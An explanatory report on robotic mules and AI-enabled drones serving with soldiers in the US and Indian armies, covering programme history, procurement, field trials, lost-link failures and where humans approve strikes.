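# AI-enabled drones and robotic mules alongside soldiers: safety, reliability and oversight

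## What robotic mules and AI-enabled drones do, and where people decide

A robotic mule is a ground robot, on wheels, tracks or legs, that carries loads for soldiers on foot. It usually brings ammunition, water or food, and may carry a wounded soldier on the way back. It can also be fitted with cameras, explosives or a machine gun. Robotic mules are a type of uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), which is any ground vehicle with no crew aboard. Armies use them together with small drones, which search for the enemy, drop munitions, or fly into a target and explode. Drones that explode on the target are called one-way attack drones, and those that can first wait over an area are called loitering munitions. "Teaming" means that soldiers and machines do different parts of the same mission at the same time and exchange information.

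Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 uncrewed ground vehicles to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Some ground vehicles and drones can follow a route or label objects in video without help, but most have a soldier operating them remotely with a screen and a controller. Much of the argument about their safety concerns what that soldier can see and still has to decide.

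### One mission, four functions

In September 2023 the US Army picked an experimental infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, to form its first platoon of soldiers and robots. All 18 people in the platoon are infantry. *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes the platoon's equipment and how it fights. A mission might run like this.

The air section, five soldiers in one vehicle, halts behind the leading rifle squads and launches a reconnaissance drone. The video shows what looks like a machine-gun position beyond a gully. Ground robots armed with machine guns move ahead of the infantry, and a robotic dog scouts low ground hidden from the drone. A load carrier brings ammunition forward. To hit the position, the air section offers the company commander either a loitering munition or a drone that drops small bombs. The commander picks one and orders the strike, and the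 reconnaissance drone stays overhead to show the result.

The gully is imaginary, but the machines and the division of labour are the platoon's. Soldiers at war in Ukraine do much the same. For *We Joined a Secret Ukrainian Robot Mission to the Front Line*, Zakharchenko (2026) went with a Ukrainian unit that uses ground robots to take food and ammunition to forward positions, under threat from Russian drones. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Imagini în premieră* that another Ukrainian regiment says it used spotting drones, strike drones and ground robots with heavy machine guns together in a single attack.

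The mission involves movement, detection, target selection and firing. A person can perform any of these functions by remote control, or the machine can perform it autonomously, meaning without continuous human input. The machine can perform some functions autonomously while a person controls the others.

Autonomy is easiest to see in movement. A soldier either flies the platoon's reconnaissance drones by hand or sets waypoints in advance for them to follow. A drone following waypoints steers itself, so its movement is autonomous, though a soldier may still do all the looking. Young and Winstead describe no such mode for the robotic dog, which a soldier steers throughout. An operator drives the armed ground robot, and a team leader works its gun.

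Detection means noticing that something is there. A soldier can do this by watching the video, or target recognition software can mark objects in the picture as possible targets. Target selection means choosing which of those objects to attack, and in this mission the commander does that. Firing means releasing the weapon. Autonomy is therefore better judged task by task than for the whole machine. A robot that drives itself but leaves the gun to a soldier raises different concerns from one that a soldier drives but whose software selects the targets.

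### Where the person decides

Soldiers call the sequence from first sighting to final check the targeting cycle. On the mission above it has five steps.

| Step | Who decides | What that person has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object | Drone operator | Live video from above |
| Identifying it | Drone operator and platoon leader | The same video, perhaps a closer view from the robotic dog, and reports of where friendly squads are |
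| Deciding to attack | Company commander | The section's report, perhaps the video, and the weapons on offer |
| Attacking | Operator of the strike drone or munition | A control tablet |
| Assessing the result | Drone operator, then the commander | Video of whatever the smoke leaves visible |

The commander has the most authority but may well have the worst view, because the decision to attack rests on an operator's interpretation of video, and video from robots leaves a lot out. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician who wrote the Modern War Institute article, drove a Talon robot in Afghanistan in 2013. He once spent nearly forty minutes edging it down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras gave a clear view of the ground just ahead of the tracks. Every few metres he stopped, switched between feeds and tried to build a three-dimensional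 picture from four grainy flat ones, while the rest of his team sat exposed. The hardware was old and his difficulty was with driving, but Rivero also reports that the satellite links Ukrainian crews use today can be slow enough to spoil the video.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. The mission works this way because nothing launches before the commander's order. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. To run the mission that way, the army would let software aboard the loitering munition pick out the machine gun and dive on it, while the operator could call off the attack. The operator would then be looking for a reason to stop the attack rather than a reason to start it, and would have only the seconds the dive takes to find one.

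Neither phrase measures how good the decision is. A commander is in the loop whether they approve a strike after glancing at a blurred picture or ask for a second pass and wait. When software has already drawn a box around the target, a glance may feel sufficient, a tendency called automation bias. Still, the difference matters where a strike could hit the wrong people. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine has kept people in the decision because civilians still live in contested areas.

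### What "AI-enabled" covers

When an army or a manufacturer calls a drone or a robotic mule "AI-enabled", the software usually does one or more of three jobs. It may help with navigation, for example by steering round obstacles, following a vehicle or holding a course without satellite positioning. It may recognise targets, which means labelling objects in sensor data. Or it may recommend weapons to an officer by matching a target with the weapons in range. Only the navigation software moves the machine, and none of the three jobs by itself involves firing a weapon.

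Ground robots are "mostly still remotely operated", according to the research institute RAND in *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Their autonomy tends to be limited to narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that a person or another system has already identified. RAND attributes this mostly to the difficulty of providing enough computing. A battlefield is at least as hard to drive through as a city street, and it has no lane markings. Putting the computer on the robot makes the robot more expensive and complicated, while putting it elsewhere makes the robot depend on a radio link again, and avoiding that link was a large part of the reason for wanting autonomy.

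With remote control, the operator survives if an enemy destroys the robot. But RAND points out that remote control does not reduce the number of people needed by much, since each machine still needs somebody to run it.

Armies want robotic mules to do more than they do now. In April 2026 the US Army asked industry for a vehicle that could resupply a rifle platoon and carry at least two casualties. It wanted both remote control and autonomous navigation, on and off roads, including in places without GPS, as Peck (2026) reported in *US Army seeks ‘last mile’ robot for medevac and resupply*. Such a request describes capabilities the Army hopes to get, and it has wanted nearly the same ones for more than twenty years.

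### Robotic mules before 2020

In 2003 the US Army began Future Combat Systems, a programme to replace much of its equipment with lighter, networked vehicles, both crewed and uncrewed. One of them was the Multifunctional Utility/Logistics and Equipment vehicle, or MULE, which Lockheed Martin developed in three versions: one to carry loads, one to deal with mines and one to carry weapons. Army AL&T (2008), the Army's acquisition magazine, put the vehicles in the 7,000-pound class and forecast that every brigade would have them within 20 years.

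Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended the Army's Future Combat Systems programme in 2009 after costs rose and schedules slipped, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Kicks MULE to the Curb* (2011). The Army tried to keep a few parts of it, including the MULE. In January 2010 it told Congress that it was dropping the transport and mine-clearing versions because they met neither fast-changing threats nor its future needs, Marina Malenic reported for Defense Daily. Lockheed Martin replied that work on the armed version continued and that it expected this version to make up about 90 percent of production, with the other two making up the rest, according to *Lockheed MULE Still Kicking* (2010).

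On July 29, 2011, the Pentagon cancelled the rest. Defense One's *Army decides MULE no longer meets its needs* (2011) is based on a letter in which the Army told Congress that a 3.5-ton vehicle was too heavy for soldiers on foot, whose needs now included an autonomous vehicle fit for air assault, in which helicopters carry troops into the fight. The Army almost certainly knew the weight already, since the 2008 article gave it as 7,000 pounds, but the job had changed. Doug Macgregor, a former Army colonel and a contributor to Breaking Defense, blamed the Army and complained that no general ever had to answer for such failures.

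The Army also cancelled the Autonomous Navigation System, which General Dynamics Robotic Systems had been building to let Army vehicles partly drive themselves over rough country. After Future Combat Systems collapsed, the Army planned to put the system on a new multi-purpose ground robot, but it dropped both in 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Cancellation of the Army’s Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) that about 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software was complete. The company had demonstrated the system on nine different vehicles, avoiding obstacles and following a lead vehicle or a set route at moderate speed.

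The missing quarter of the software included the hardest parts, which were driving at higher speeds and safely following a soldier. Following a soldier without running into him is most of a robotic mule's job. The system also had not reached independent operational testing, in which people other than the maker and the programme's staff try it outside controlled conditions. The demonstrations were therefore encouraging, but nobody could say how often the system would fail in use.

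The Army did not cite technical failure as its reason for stopping. An expert team spent ten days comparing the system with six others and found its basic navigation nothing special, though it had worked off-road, where the commercial systems had hardly been tried. The team ran no field trials and used no test data. It also noted that the Army had no requirement for the system. A year later, GAO likewise found that although commanders had urgently asked for robots to deal with roadside bombs, the Pentagon had never formally validated a need for a self-driving ground vehicle.

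Legged robots were meant to go where wheeled vehicles could not. Boston Dynamics, a Massachusetts robotics company, built a four-legged robot named BigDog with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its two-stroke go-kart engine made it loud. Scientific American reported that DARPA set a limit of 70 decibels for BigDog's successor, the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), and wanted it to be able to travel without preset coordinates.

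Seck (2015), in *Marine Corps Shelves Futuristic Robo Mule Due to Noise Concerns*, reports that the Marine Corps shelved the LS3, a robotic mule, because of concerns about its noise. A $32 million contract in 2010 called for a robot that could carry at least 400 pounds. A second contract in 2013, worth almost $10 million, called for it to follow troops over rugged ground, obey spoken and visual commands, and use a quieter power supply. In the summer of 2014, Marines took the LS3 on patrol during a large Pacific exercise. It crossed rough terrain and responded to commands, but it sounded like a lawnmower. Kyle Olson, a spokesman for the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, said the Marines saw "a loud robot that's going to give away their position". It was also unclear how a patrol would repair such a large machine or where in the patrol it should walk.

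With the last of the money, the team built Spot, an electric robot the size of a large dog. Spot was quiet, but it could carry only about 40 pounds and lacked the LS3's autonomy. Captain James Pineiro of the laboratory thought it might suit reconnaissance but said it was "completely controller-driven". By December 2015 both robots were in storage. Spot is the only machine in this history whose recorded reasons for being shelved include a lack of autonomy. The others were too heavy, too loud, too hard to fit into a unit, or designed for a need the Army no longer had.

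Later plans were more modest. In 2017 the Army planned to buy 20 robotic mules and send them out with brigades for a year, each to carry 1,000 pounds and cover 60 miles within 72 hours, according to DSIAC's *Army Revamps Strategy to Acquire Robotic Mules* (2017). That effort, the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, produced the Hunter Wolf, a load carrier about the size of a quad bike. The idea of an armed mule later returned. A photograph in Task & Purpose's *The Army wants an unmanned ground vehicle to evacuate wounded* shows soldiers using a Hunter Wolf in an April 2026 exercise, with a heavy machine gun on top that a soldier operates remotely.

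### Safety, reliability and oversight

A system is safe if it causes no unintended harm, to its own side or to anyone else. It is reliable if it does its task under stated conditions, such as carrying a given load over a given distance in a given climate. Oversight means that people can understand what the system is doing, stop it, and answer for the result.

A system can be safe, reliable or subject to human oversight without being all three. In 2014 the LS3 did a fair part of what its makers had promised, and Marines were in charge of it throughout, but its engine noise could have drawn fire onto the patrol it was meant to help. A supply robot that halts at any sign of trouble may never hurt anyone and still be useless to a squad that is out of ammunition. A munition could reliably hit exactly what its software selected, but act too fast for anyone to oversee the choice or stop it.

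Rivero's account of Afghanistan shows how an unreliable robot can put people in danger. The operator had full control of Rivero's robot while the signal held, but the robot regularly lost contact behind buildings and in ditches. This was his team's most common cause of mission failure. When it happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb, which the robot was meant to prevent, and disarm it by hand.

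"Lost link" is the general term for both the loss of communication with a machine and whatever the machine is set to do next. RAND notes that jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits how far the robot can go, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. Young and Winstead warn that a platoon's own radios, drones and robots can also jam one another unless somebody plans the frequencies.

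After losing its link, a machine may stop, go back or carry on, depending on its setting, and each option has drawbacks. If it stops, somebody may have to fetch it. The NOMAD, a supply robot that US soldiers tried in the Mojave Desert in 2026, has no return function, so soldiers must recover it when the link drops, according to *Роботи вместо войници*, from the Bulgarian outlet Dnes.bg. If a machine carries on and can also select targets, its supervisor is no longer on the loop because they cannot stop it without a link.

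Both soldiers and software can misidentify people. On the mission above, the figures beyond the gully might be enemy gunners, villagers, or a friendly squad that has moved faster than planned. The last is a real possibility in a platoon that sends machines ahead of its infantry and has to track separate, moving front lines for drones, ground robots and people.

Mechanical faults are probably more common. Mud, rough ground and mine blasts damage tracks, motors and control systems, and Rivero thinks ground robots face harder conditions than drones. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American bomb-disposal teams shipped broken robots back to the makers in Massachusetts, which is practical only while a war is slow.

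Operators become overloaded when controlling the machines takes more attention than they can give. In July 2024 a US cavalry troop ran four robotic combat vehicles from two control vehicles and found that it needed a third control vehicle, as Lacdan (2024) reports in *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*. The Army sometimes used two soldiers for one robot, although its stated aim was for one soldier to control many. Training helps up to a point. The soldiers at Fort Moore became proficient with all their equipment in a week, with the manufacturers' representatives at hand, but Small Wars Journal describes ground robots as harder to learn than they look, because the driver has to understand terrain in a way that a drone pilot does not.

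Unclear responsibility is the hardest failure to notice beforehand, since everything may appear to work. Suppose one of the platoon's armed robots shoots the wrong person. One soldier drove it there, another fired, a section leader controlled the rate of fire, the platoon leader chose the robot's position, and a company commander ordered the attack. If software had labelled the target, its developers and whoever approved it for use would also have played a part. Each could truthfully point to someone else's role. In January 2025, when Young and Winstead published their account, the Army was still working out its policy on how small units should train with and use armed drones and loitering munitions, weapons that behave partly like aircraft and partly like artillery.

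## India: legged robots and drones with infantry

The Indian Army's Multi-Utility Legged Equipment, or MULE, is a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kg and carries 12 to 15 kg (roughly 26 to 33 pounds). That is less than the 40 pounds or so carried by Spot, the robot that the US Marines shelved in 2015. The Indian robot is unrelated to the 3.5-ton American vehicle with the same initials. India set out to buy a load carrier for mountain posts, but within three years its soldiers were using the robot mostly to look for infiltrators. By then, robot dogs with rifles on their backs had also appeared at a parade and in an exercise.

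### The first hundred

The Ministry of Defence's *Request for Technical and Commercial Proposal for Quantity 100 Robotic Mule* (January 23, 2023) invited bids under a fast-track emergency procedure. Banerjee reported in *Indian Army to get robotic mules, jetpack suits, tethered drones* that several forward posts still relied on live mules for goods and rations. The Army wanted a robot that could carry 10 kg, get up after a fall, avoid obstacles, and walk set routes autonomously for more than three hours.

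Sources differ on how high the robotic mule had to work. Banerjee gives altitudes "over 10,000 feet", while The Defense Post's *Indian Army Seeks Local Robotic Mules to Replace Animal Transport* gives up to 3,000 metres, which is slightly lower. The difference matters in Ladakh, on the Chinese border, where even the main town is at about 3,500 metres.

The Army signed a contract for 100 robots in September 2023, according to ThePrint's *Robo-dogs that can fire, surveil & carry load* (2024). Defence Watch's *Indian Army to replace traditional mule transport with drones, robots* puts the price at 285 crore rupees (2.85 billion), just under the 300-crore ceiling for emergency contracts. That is 28.5 million rupees per robot, including any accessories. Millennium Post's *AeroArc Robotic Mule* (2025) reports that the seller, AeroArc of New Delhi, delivered all 100 in June 2024.

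ThePrint mentions only one check before delivery, a pre-dispatch inspection of 25 robots. Such an inspection can confirm that the robots match the order, but it cannot show how well they will hold up through a mountain winter. The first 100 robots were in effect the trial, since ThePrint's sources in the defence establishment said the Army would place a larger order if they performed well.

### On the Line of Control

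Reporters from ETV Bharat, an Indian news network, watched a MULE patrol with soldiers in thick forest in the Sunderbani sector of the Line of Control, which separates the parts of Kashmir held by India and Pakistan. The robot walks four to five metres ahead of the soldiers. According to the reporters, it signals its operator when it detects suspicious movement or a bomb, but they describe no occasion when it did so. At that distance, a bomb set off by the robot could also injure the soldiers behind it.

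The MULE has all-round cameras, thermal and infrared sensors, radar and object recognition software, according to Indian Defense News' *Indian Army's Robotic Mules Strengthen Border Surveillance Along J&K Frontiers*, which relays a Times of India report of November 2026. If the software labels people or weapons, it is a form of target recognition, and the most useful figure would be how often it mistakes a herder for an infiltrator, which the report does not give.

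ThePrint's sources said a soldier controls the robot with a remote device. The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) gives a control range of up to 10 km, over Wi-Fi nearby and 4G mobile networks farther away. A 4G link needs a base station within reach, and hills block radio signals, so 10 km is probably a best case. iDNES.cz's *Ještě před pár lety to byla fantazie, teď realita* gives the same range and adds that the robot can also work autonomously. Neither account explains what the robot does if it loses its link.

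Published figures for battery life differ even more. Patrika gives ten hours on a charge and iDNES.cz gives up to twenty, though the tender asked for only a little over three. Asianet Newsable quotes AeroArc's chief executive, Arjun Agarwal, as saying the robot can move for "three years", presumably a slip for three hours. If a patrol planned on twenty hours and the battery lasted only three, soldiers would have to carry the 50 kg robot back.

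An official has also claimed that robotic mules played a crucial role in surveillance and logistics during Operation Sindoor, the fighting with Pakistan from May 7 to 10, 2025. The official made the claim that August, when the Army took reporters to Sunderbani to see its new equipment. *Army goes high-tech along LoC* (Abrol, 2025) reports the claim but gives no example of what the robots did. The article also says the MULE operates in swarms, but the drill it describes involved soldiers and vehicles.

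Nobody in these accounts mentions a fall, a lost link or a false alarm. Legged robots do fall over, so the omission probably reflects the reporters' choice of sources more than the machine's performance. The public claims for the MULE come mainly from its buyer and its maker, who both have reasons to speak well of it.

The number of robots is disputed. Unnamed defence sources told the Times of India that "hundreds" were already deployed along the Line of Control and the border in Jammu. The ministry's tender and the 2023 contract cover 100 for the whole Army, and some of those went elsewhere. Patrika describes robot dogs training in the western desert, and Asianet Newsable reports that the Special Forces received theirs in 2024. The Army may have placed a second order, which the 2023 tender would not show, or the sources may have counted other robots or spoken loosely. The discrepancy is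 unresolved, and only the figure of 100 is documented.

A second order would also be some evidence of reliability, because ThePrint's sources had said a larger purchase would depend on performance. The evidence would be weak, since armies have many other reasons to reorder equipment.

### From carrying loads to carrying a rifle

The move away from carrying loads began before the first robot arrived. In 2024 one of ThePrint's sources described the MULEs as "basically for surveillance" in mountains or in places where soldiers suspected militants were hiding. The source added that they could carry small arms and engage an enemy. This is not very surprising, because a 15 kg payload relieves one soldier of only part of a load but is easily enough for a camera or a rifle weighing a few kilograms.

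Patrika reports that soldiers in a desert exercise, part of an operation called Trishul, successfully used the robots to search for the enemy, carry weapons and provide fire support. The article does not make clear whether "fire support" means that a robot fired a weapon or that it helped soldiers aim theirs.

Robot dogs with rifles mounted on their backs marched beside troops in the Republic Day parade in New Delhi on January 26, 2026, Free Press Journal reported. Organiser's *Republic Day Parade* (2026) identifies them as MULEs. The parade shows that the robots can carry rifles, but not how accurately the rifles can be fired from them.

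The next public appearance was closer to a combat task. Yudh Abhyas, an annual exercise of the Indian and US armies, began its 2026 edition on September 15 with about 600 soldiers. At Auli, in the Himalayan state of Uttarakhand, assault teams practised clearing buildings and rooms with help from drones, robotic dogs, live dogs and snipers, according to Business Standard's *India, US troops conduct counter-terror drills in Yudh Abhyas 2026* (2026). Images from the site show a robotic dog with an assault rifle doing "some combat related activities that would normally be done by soldiers", according to The Tribune's *Armed robotic dogs, nano-drones join Indo-US troops for urban clearance drills*. The Tribune does not identify those activities, the robot's model or which army owned it, so the robot may not have been a MULE.

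Zee News' *दुश्मन के अड्डे में पहले घुसेगा गन वाला Robot Dog* (2026) describes a video in which a soldier controls a robot with a gun as it climbs a hillside. The article is careless, calling the exercise's canines "cannibals", but the video it describes is the best available evidence of who was steering the robot.

| Role | Who steers | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying loads | A soldier with a remote device; the tender also required autonomous walking on set routes | Nobody; the load is supplies |
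| Patrol and surveillance | Probably a soldier, since the robot's alerts go to an operator | No weapon described |
| Supporting ambushes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Republic Day parade | Not stated | Nobody |
| Clearing buildings at Yudh Abhyas | A soldier, in the video that Zee News describes | Not stated |

The gaps in the last column matter most because they leave open whether a soldier aims and fires the rifle through the robot's camera or software does part or all of that work. iDNES.cz writes that the robot's cameras and radars can detect any threat and shoot it down with a firing platform, but it doesn't mention a person's role between detection and firing. This does not establish that Indian robots choose their own targets. Remote firing by a soldier is by far the most likely arrangement, but this is only an inference from the fact that a soldier steers the robot with a remote device.

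Indian Defense News reports that the Army increasingly uses the robots to support ambushes during encounters with infiltrators. This use deserves the closest attention because soldiers in an ambush usually open fire within seconds, often at night. If they rely on a robot's sensor to judge whether the people on the path are armed, a sensor error could lead to unarmed people being shot, even when a soldier pulls the trigger.

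### Param and the search for a real load carrier

The Army is phasing out its animal mules, according to Defence Watch, but it still needs something to carry supplies. In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence asked industry about 2,715 cargo drones for high-altitude border posts (Kumar, 2026, *MoD Seeks 2,715 Logistic Drones for Indian Army Border Operations*). The Army is also trying a ground robot called Param, from General Autonomy, a start-up in Bengaluru.

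Param is meant to carry ammunition, weapons and surveillance gear up steep slopes and narrow tracks, and to help bring back casualties. It can move autonomously or by remote control. In May 2026 the Army was running field trials of Param's endurance, carrying capacity, handling of difficult ground, communications and performance in harsh weather, according to India TV. India TV doesn't give any results, the standard Param has to meet, or a figure for carrying capacity, which matters most for a robot that is supposed to improve on the MULE.

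In November, Param ran the fastest lap in a race between three four-legged robots at a technology fair in Bengaluru. Its co-founder Farid Ahsan said the real test was reliability at the front, according to Head Topics' *India Drone Robotics Market Surges as Defense Contracts Reach 15.8 Billion Rupees*, a summary of a report by the broadcaster CNA. He is surely right, because a prepared track has no ice, mud or jamming.

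Make in India Defence's *Questionnaire for Design and Development of Hexa-Pedal Robotic Mule*, a document from the Army's infantry directorate, gives a better idea of what a thorough trial would examine. It is addressed to companies that might develop a six-legged load carrier. It asks whether the robot can return to base by itself if communication fails or power runs low, how it avoids colliding with personnel, whether it has an emergency shutdown, and what happens when a sensor fails. It also asks about navigating without GPS and about following a human operator, which the cancelled American navigation system never did safely.

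These are the right questions, and they show that the officers who buy robotic mules know how the machines can fail. But the questionnaire sets no minimum performance standards. A company can describe how "effectively" its robot avoids obstacles without reporting how many it hit. The listed payloads are ammunition, medical supplies, tools, stretchers and surveillance equipment. They don't include a mounted weapon, so the questionnaire has no questions about who could fire one or what would stop it firing.

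Indian manufacturers have trouble building durable products. CNA's *'Nobody is going to help us'* (2026) reports that they depend on imported parts and unpredictable military orders. Small Wars Journal adds that the government banned Chinese components from military drones in 2023, and that private firms hesitate to invest without knowing what the armed forces plan to buy. Officials call the MULE indigenous, but iDNES.cz reports that AeroArc assembles it under an American licence. The Army might therefore depend on a foreign company to find or correct a fault in the MULE's software.

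### Drones in every infantry battalion

Drones have spread through the Indian infantry much faster than legged robots. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Ajay Kumar, the director general of infantry, said that 380 battalions each had an Ashni drone platoon. Each platoon has at least four surveillance drones and six armed ones, according to ThePrint's *Army equips 380 infantry battalions with 'Ashney' drone platoons* (2025). The armed drones include one-way attack drones and others that drop munitions. The Week (2025) gives 385 battalions and describes all six armed drones as loitering munitions. With 380 battalions, the infantry would have about 3,800 drones, including about 2,280 armed ones.

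Each platoon has about 25 specially trained soldiers, and its drones fly a few kilometres at low altitude, according to The Tribune's *Western Command validates operational preparedness of new Ashni specialist drone platoons*. In principle, a battalion can now find and strike a target without asking anyone else for artillery or aircraft. This is quicker and moves the decision to attack down to more junior officers. The published description does not specify who in a battalion may approve a strike.

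The speed of the change is a reason for some caution. The army chief announced the platoons in July 2025, and General Kumar reported 380 of them equipped about three months later. Officials described them as fully established only in May 2026, according to IANS's *Indian Army raises 'drone warriors' in a year*. Training 25 people to use ten drones without hitting their own side takes longer than issuing the drones. Western Command said it had validated its platoons during an exercise called Ram Prahaar, but that was the Army's assessment of its own units.

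The Indian Army tested manned-unmanned teaming in April 2025 during Exercise Sarvshakti in Sikkim and North Bengal. Drones carried out surveillance, mapping and target identification, and ground troops responded to what they found. The Army said this validated the concept at the tactical level, according to India Today NE's *Army tests new war tactics with manned-unmanned teaming at Ex Sarvshakti exercise*. It is unclear whether the targets were identified by software or by operators watching the video. If operators did it, the exercise tested communication between soldiers more than it tested AI.

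Exercise Drone Prahaar, in July 2025, dealt partly with airspace deconfliction, which means keeping aircraft and projectiles out of each other's way. This gets harder as the number of drones grows. Three neighbouring battalions may have thirty drones between them, flying in the same airspace as helicopters and artillery shells. Somebody has to assign heights, areas or times and know when a drone has strayed.

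The exercise also tested the "sensor-to-shooter" link, which sends a target's position from the drone that found it to whoever will attack it. Without such a link, an operator may read coordinates over the radio while another soldier writes them down, and either can get a digit wrong. A direct link prevents those errors, but it also removes a pause in which somebody might have questioned the target, for example if the drone's operator had mistaken a friendly patrol for the enemy.

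India Today NE's *Exercise Drone Prahaar* reports that the exercise covered these matters, along with secure communications, and praises the result. It gives no information on attack times, lost links, near misses or who had to approve a strike. Exercises that find problems are often more useful than those that find none, but armies rarely publicise them.

### India's framework for trustworthy military AI

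India has a framework for judging military AI, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI). The Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) launched it on October 17, 2024, four months after AeroArc delivered the MULEs. DRDO is the state agency that develops much of India's military technology. DRDO (2024) describes a risk-based assessment with five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework sets criteria for evaluating a system, and accompanying guidelines give developers specific measures for meeting them.

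The announcement does not specify tests for its principles. For a legged robot with a rifle, the principles might reasonably require the maker to show how well the recognition software works in snow, dust and darkness, and how often it fails. Evaluators would try to jam or take over the control link, since Chauhan stressed that systems must withstand enemy attack as well as work as intended. They would also check that the rifle cannot go off when the robot stumbles or loses its signal. The operator would need to see why the software had marked a figure as a threat.

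Fairness matters in a weapon because, in a border district where villagers and infiltrators can look much alike, software that wrongly flags one group of civilians more often than others puts that group in danger. Privacy would apply to the cameras the robot carries past villagers' homes.

The five principles of the ETAI framework don't include human control or accountability, though the detailed criteria may cover them. A robot could apparently be reliable, secure, transparent, fair and respectful of privacy even if nobody had decided whether a soldier must approve each shot or who answers for a bad one. Because the framework evaluates AI, it may cover the software that keeps the robot on its feet but not the trigger, if a soldier fires the rifle entirely by remote control. Ordinary weapon testing would then have to cover the trigger.

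A risk-based assessment should become stricter as the potential harm increases. A robot assessed as a load carrier would then need another assessment before it took part in an ambush, and another before it carried a rifle. The MULE has moved through all three roles, and the Army bought it before the framework existed. The DRDO announcement does not mention systems already in service.

A DRDO laboratory developed the ETAI framework, and DRDO has promised to play a key role in implementing it, so the organisation would have a conflict of interest when assessing systems it had built itself. The armed forces also have a Defence AI Council for strategic guidance and a Defence AI Project Agency to support the adoption of AI (Gowri, 2025). The law firm JSA considers India's military AI policies robust on paper but weakened by poor coordination and a lack of legal enforceability, and it reports that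 experts recommend a separate Defence AI Regulatory Authority.

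## US Army desert trials: supply robots and small drones

In July 2026, American soldiers took a supply robot and several kinds of small drone into the Mojave Desert. They talked freely about faults, which Indian accounts of the MULE hardly mention, so their exercise shows much more about how these machines fail. Most of the faults were minor, but they often led to soldiers walking, climbing or waiting in places the machines should have kept them out of.

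### Machines before soldiers

The US Army is planning platoons that mix soldiers with robots and drones, which it calls human-machine integrated formations. Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Judy, a military deputy for the programme, said the goal was "having machines, not soldiers, make first contact with the enemy", according to The Washington Times (2025). First contact is when two opposing forces meet. Under the plan, a robot would go round the corner first, so the enemy would use up a mine or reveal a machine gun by attacking equipment rather than a soldier. The Army wants one version for armoured units and another for infantry. Judy said it also wanted standard controls, so that running the machines would take less of a soldier's attention.

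The Army first requested money for these formations in its 2025 budget, a modest $33 million (Defense News, 2024). It plans to field the first platoon in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The Army set that date in March 2025, and its record with ground robots gives some reason to expect a delay.

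Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, described the same aim in February 2026, telling The Washington Times (2026) that he wanted to ensure "the first thing that the enemy sees is not American soldiers". His priorities were getting through obstacles such as minefields, resupplying troops under attack and bringing back the wounded. Resupply is probably the easiest of these jobs to hand to a machine, since the route is often known and nobody has to choose a target.

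A robot can take a soldier's place at first contact only if its operator can stay well behind it. This proved difficult in the desert.

### Ten days at Fort Irwin

Project Convergence is the Army's main annual experiment with new equipment. The 2026 event, Capstone 6, ran from July 20 to 29 at Fort Irwin, California, according to the US Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*. It was the largest so far, with about 10,000 participants and more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations to test, DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* reports. Most of the soldiers came from the US 4th Infantry Division. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand also sent troops.

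Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that soldiers tested equipment including drones, autonomous vehicles, command systems that use AI, and electronic warfare systems. They fought mock battles against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at Fort Irwin and is free to make its own plans. This makes the exercise a much harder test of equipment than a demonstration, where everyone knows what will happen next.

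The Army chiefly wanted to test Next Generation Command and Control, a network that collects data from across a division and uses AI to help commanders decide faster, rather than robots and drones. It is unclear how far the drones were connected to this network. The defence company Anduril said its drone was, but the soldiers interviewed for DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) either said their drones were not connected or did not know. A soldier who does not know whether headquarters can see his drone's video cannot tell whether anyone else is checking his targets.

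Earlier exercises had shown that the Army was far from using these machines in quantity. In September 2025 a battalion-level commander in the 82nd Airborne Division wanted 42 drones in the air at once over Fort Irwin and got four, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). Soldiers had already fought alongside robots in the Capstone 5 exercise in March 2025, and one lesson was that the Army needed more robots, according to Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025).

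### NOMAD, the supply robot

NOMAD is a small ground vehicle from Hendrick Motorsports Technical Solutions, a company related to the NASCAR racing team. At Fort Irwin, soldiers used it mainly to take supplies forward, though it could also carry casualties. The soldiers described it to Business Insider, and Dnes.bg relayed their comments.

Sergeant First Class Alex Alcantar said his soldiers had used the robot "probably" 12 or 13 times and found it extremely useful because it moved supplies forward while exposing very few people. One person drives it using a tablet with a camera view and steering buttons. Loading it and setting off took no more than five minutes. As the soldiers described it, the robot made no decisions of its own, and the work it saved them was carrying supplies.

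The most serious problem was that ridges cut the range of the control link from about 600 metres to about 200, which left the operator able to reach only a ninth of the area. If a squad 500 metres away needs ammunition, an operator with the full range can stay where he is. With the shorter range, he has to follow the robot for 300 metres, which puts him well within rifle range of anyone firing at the squad. He could instead climb a ridge to improve the signal, but the enemy could then see him more easily.

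When the link fails completely, NOMAD does not drive back on its own, so a soldier has to retrieve it. The robot will most likely have stopped out of the operator's sight, behind a ridge or in a dip, on a route that an enemy may already be watching. A soldier carrying ammunition could have chosen when to move and which way to go, but one recovering the robot has to go where it stopped. Leaving it is sometimes sensible, but then the squad goes without its supplies and the Army loses a vehicle.

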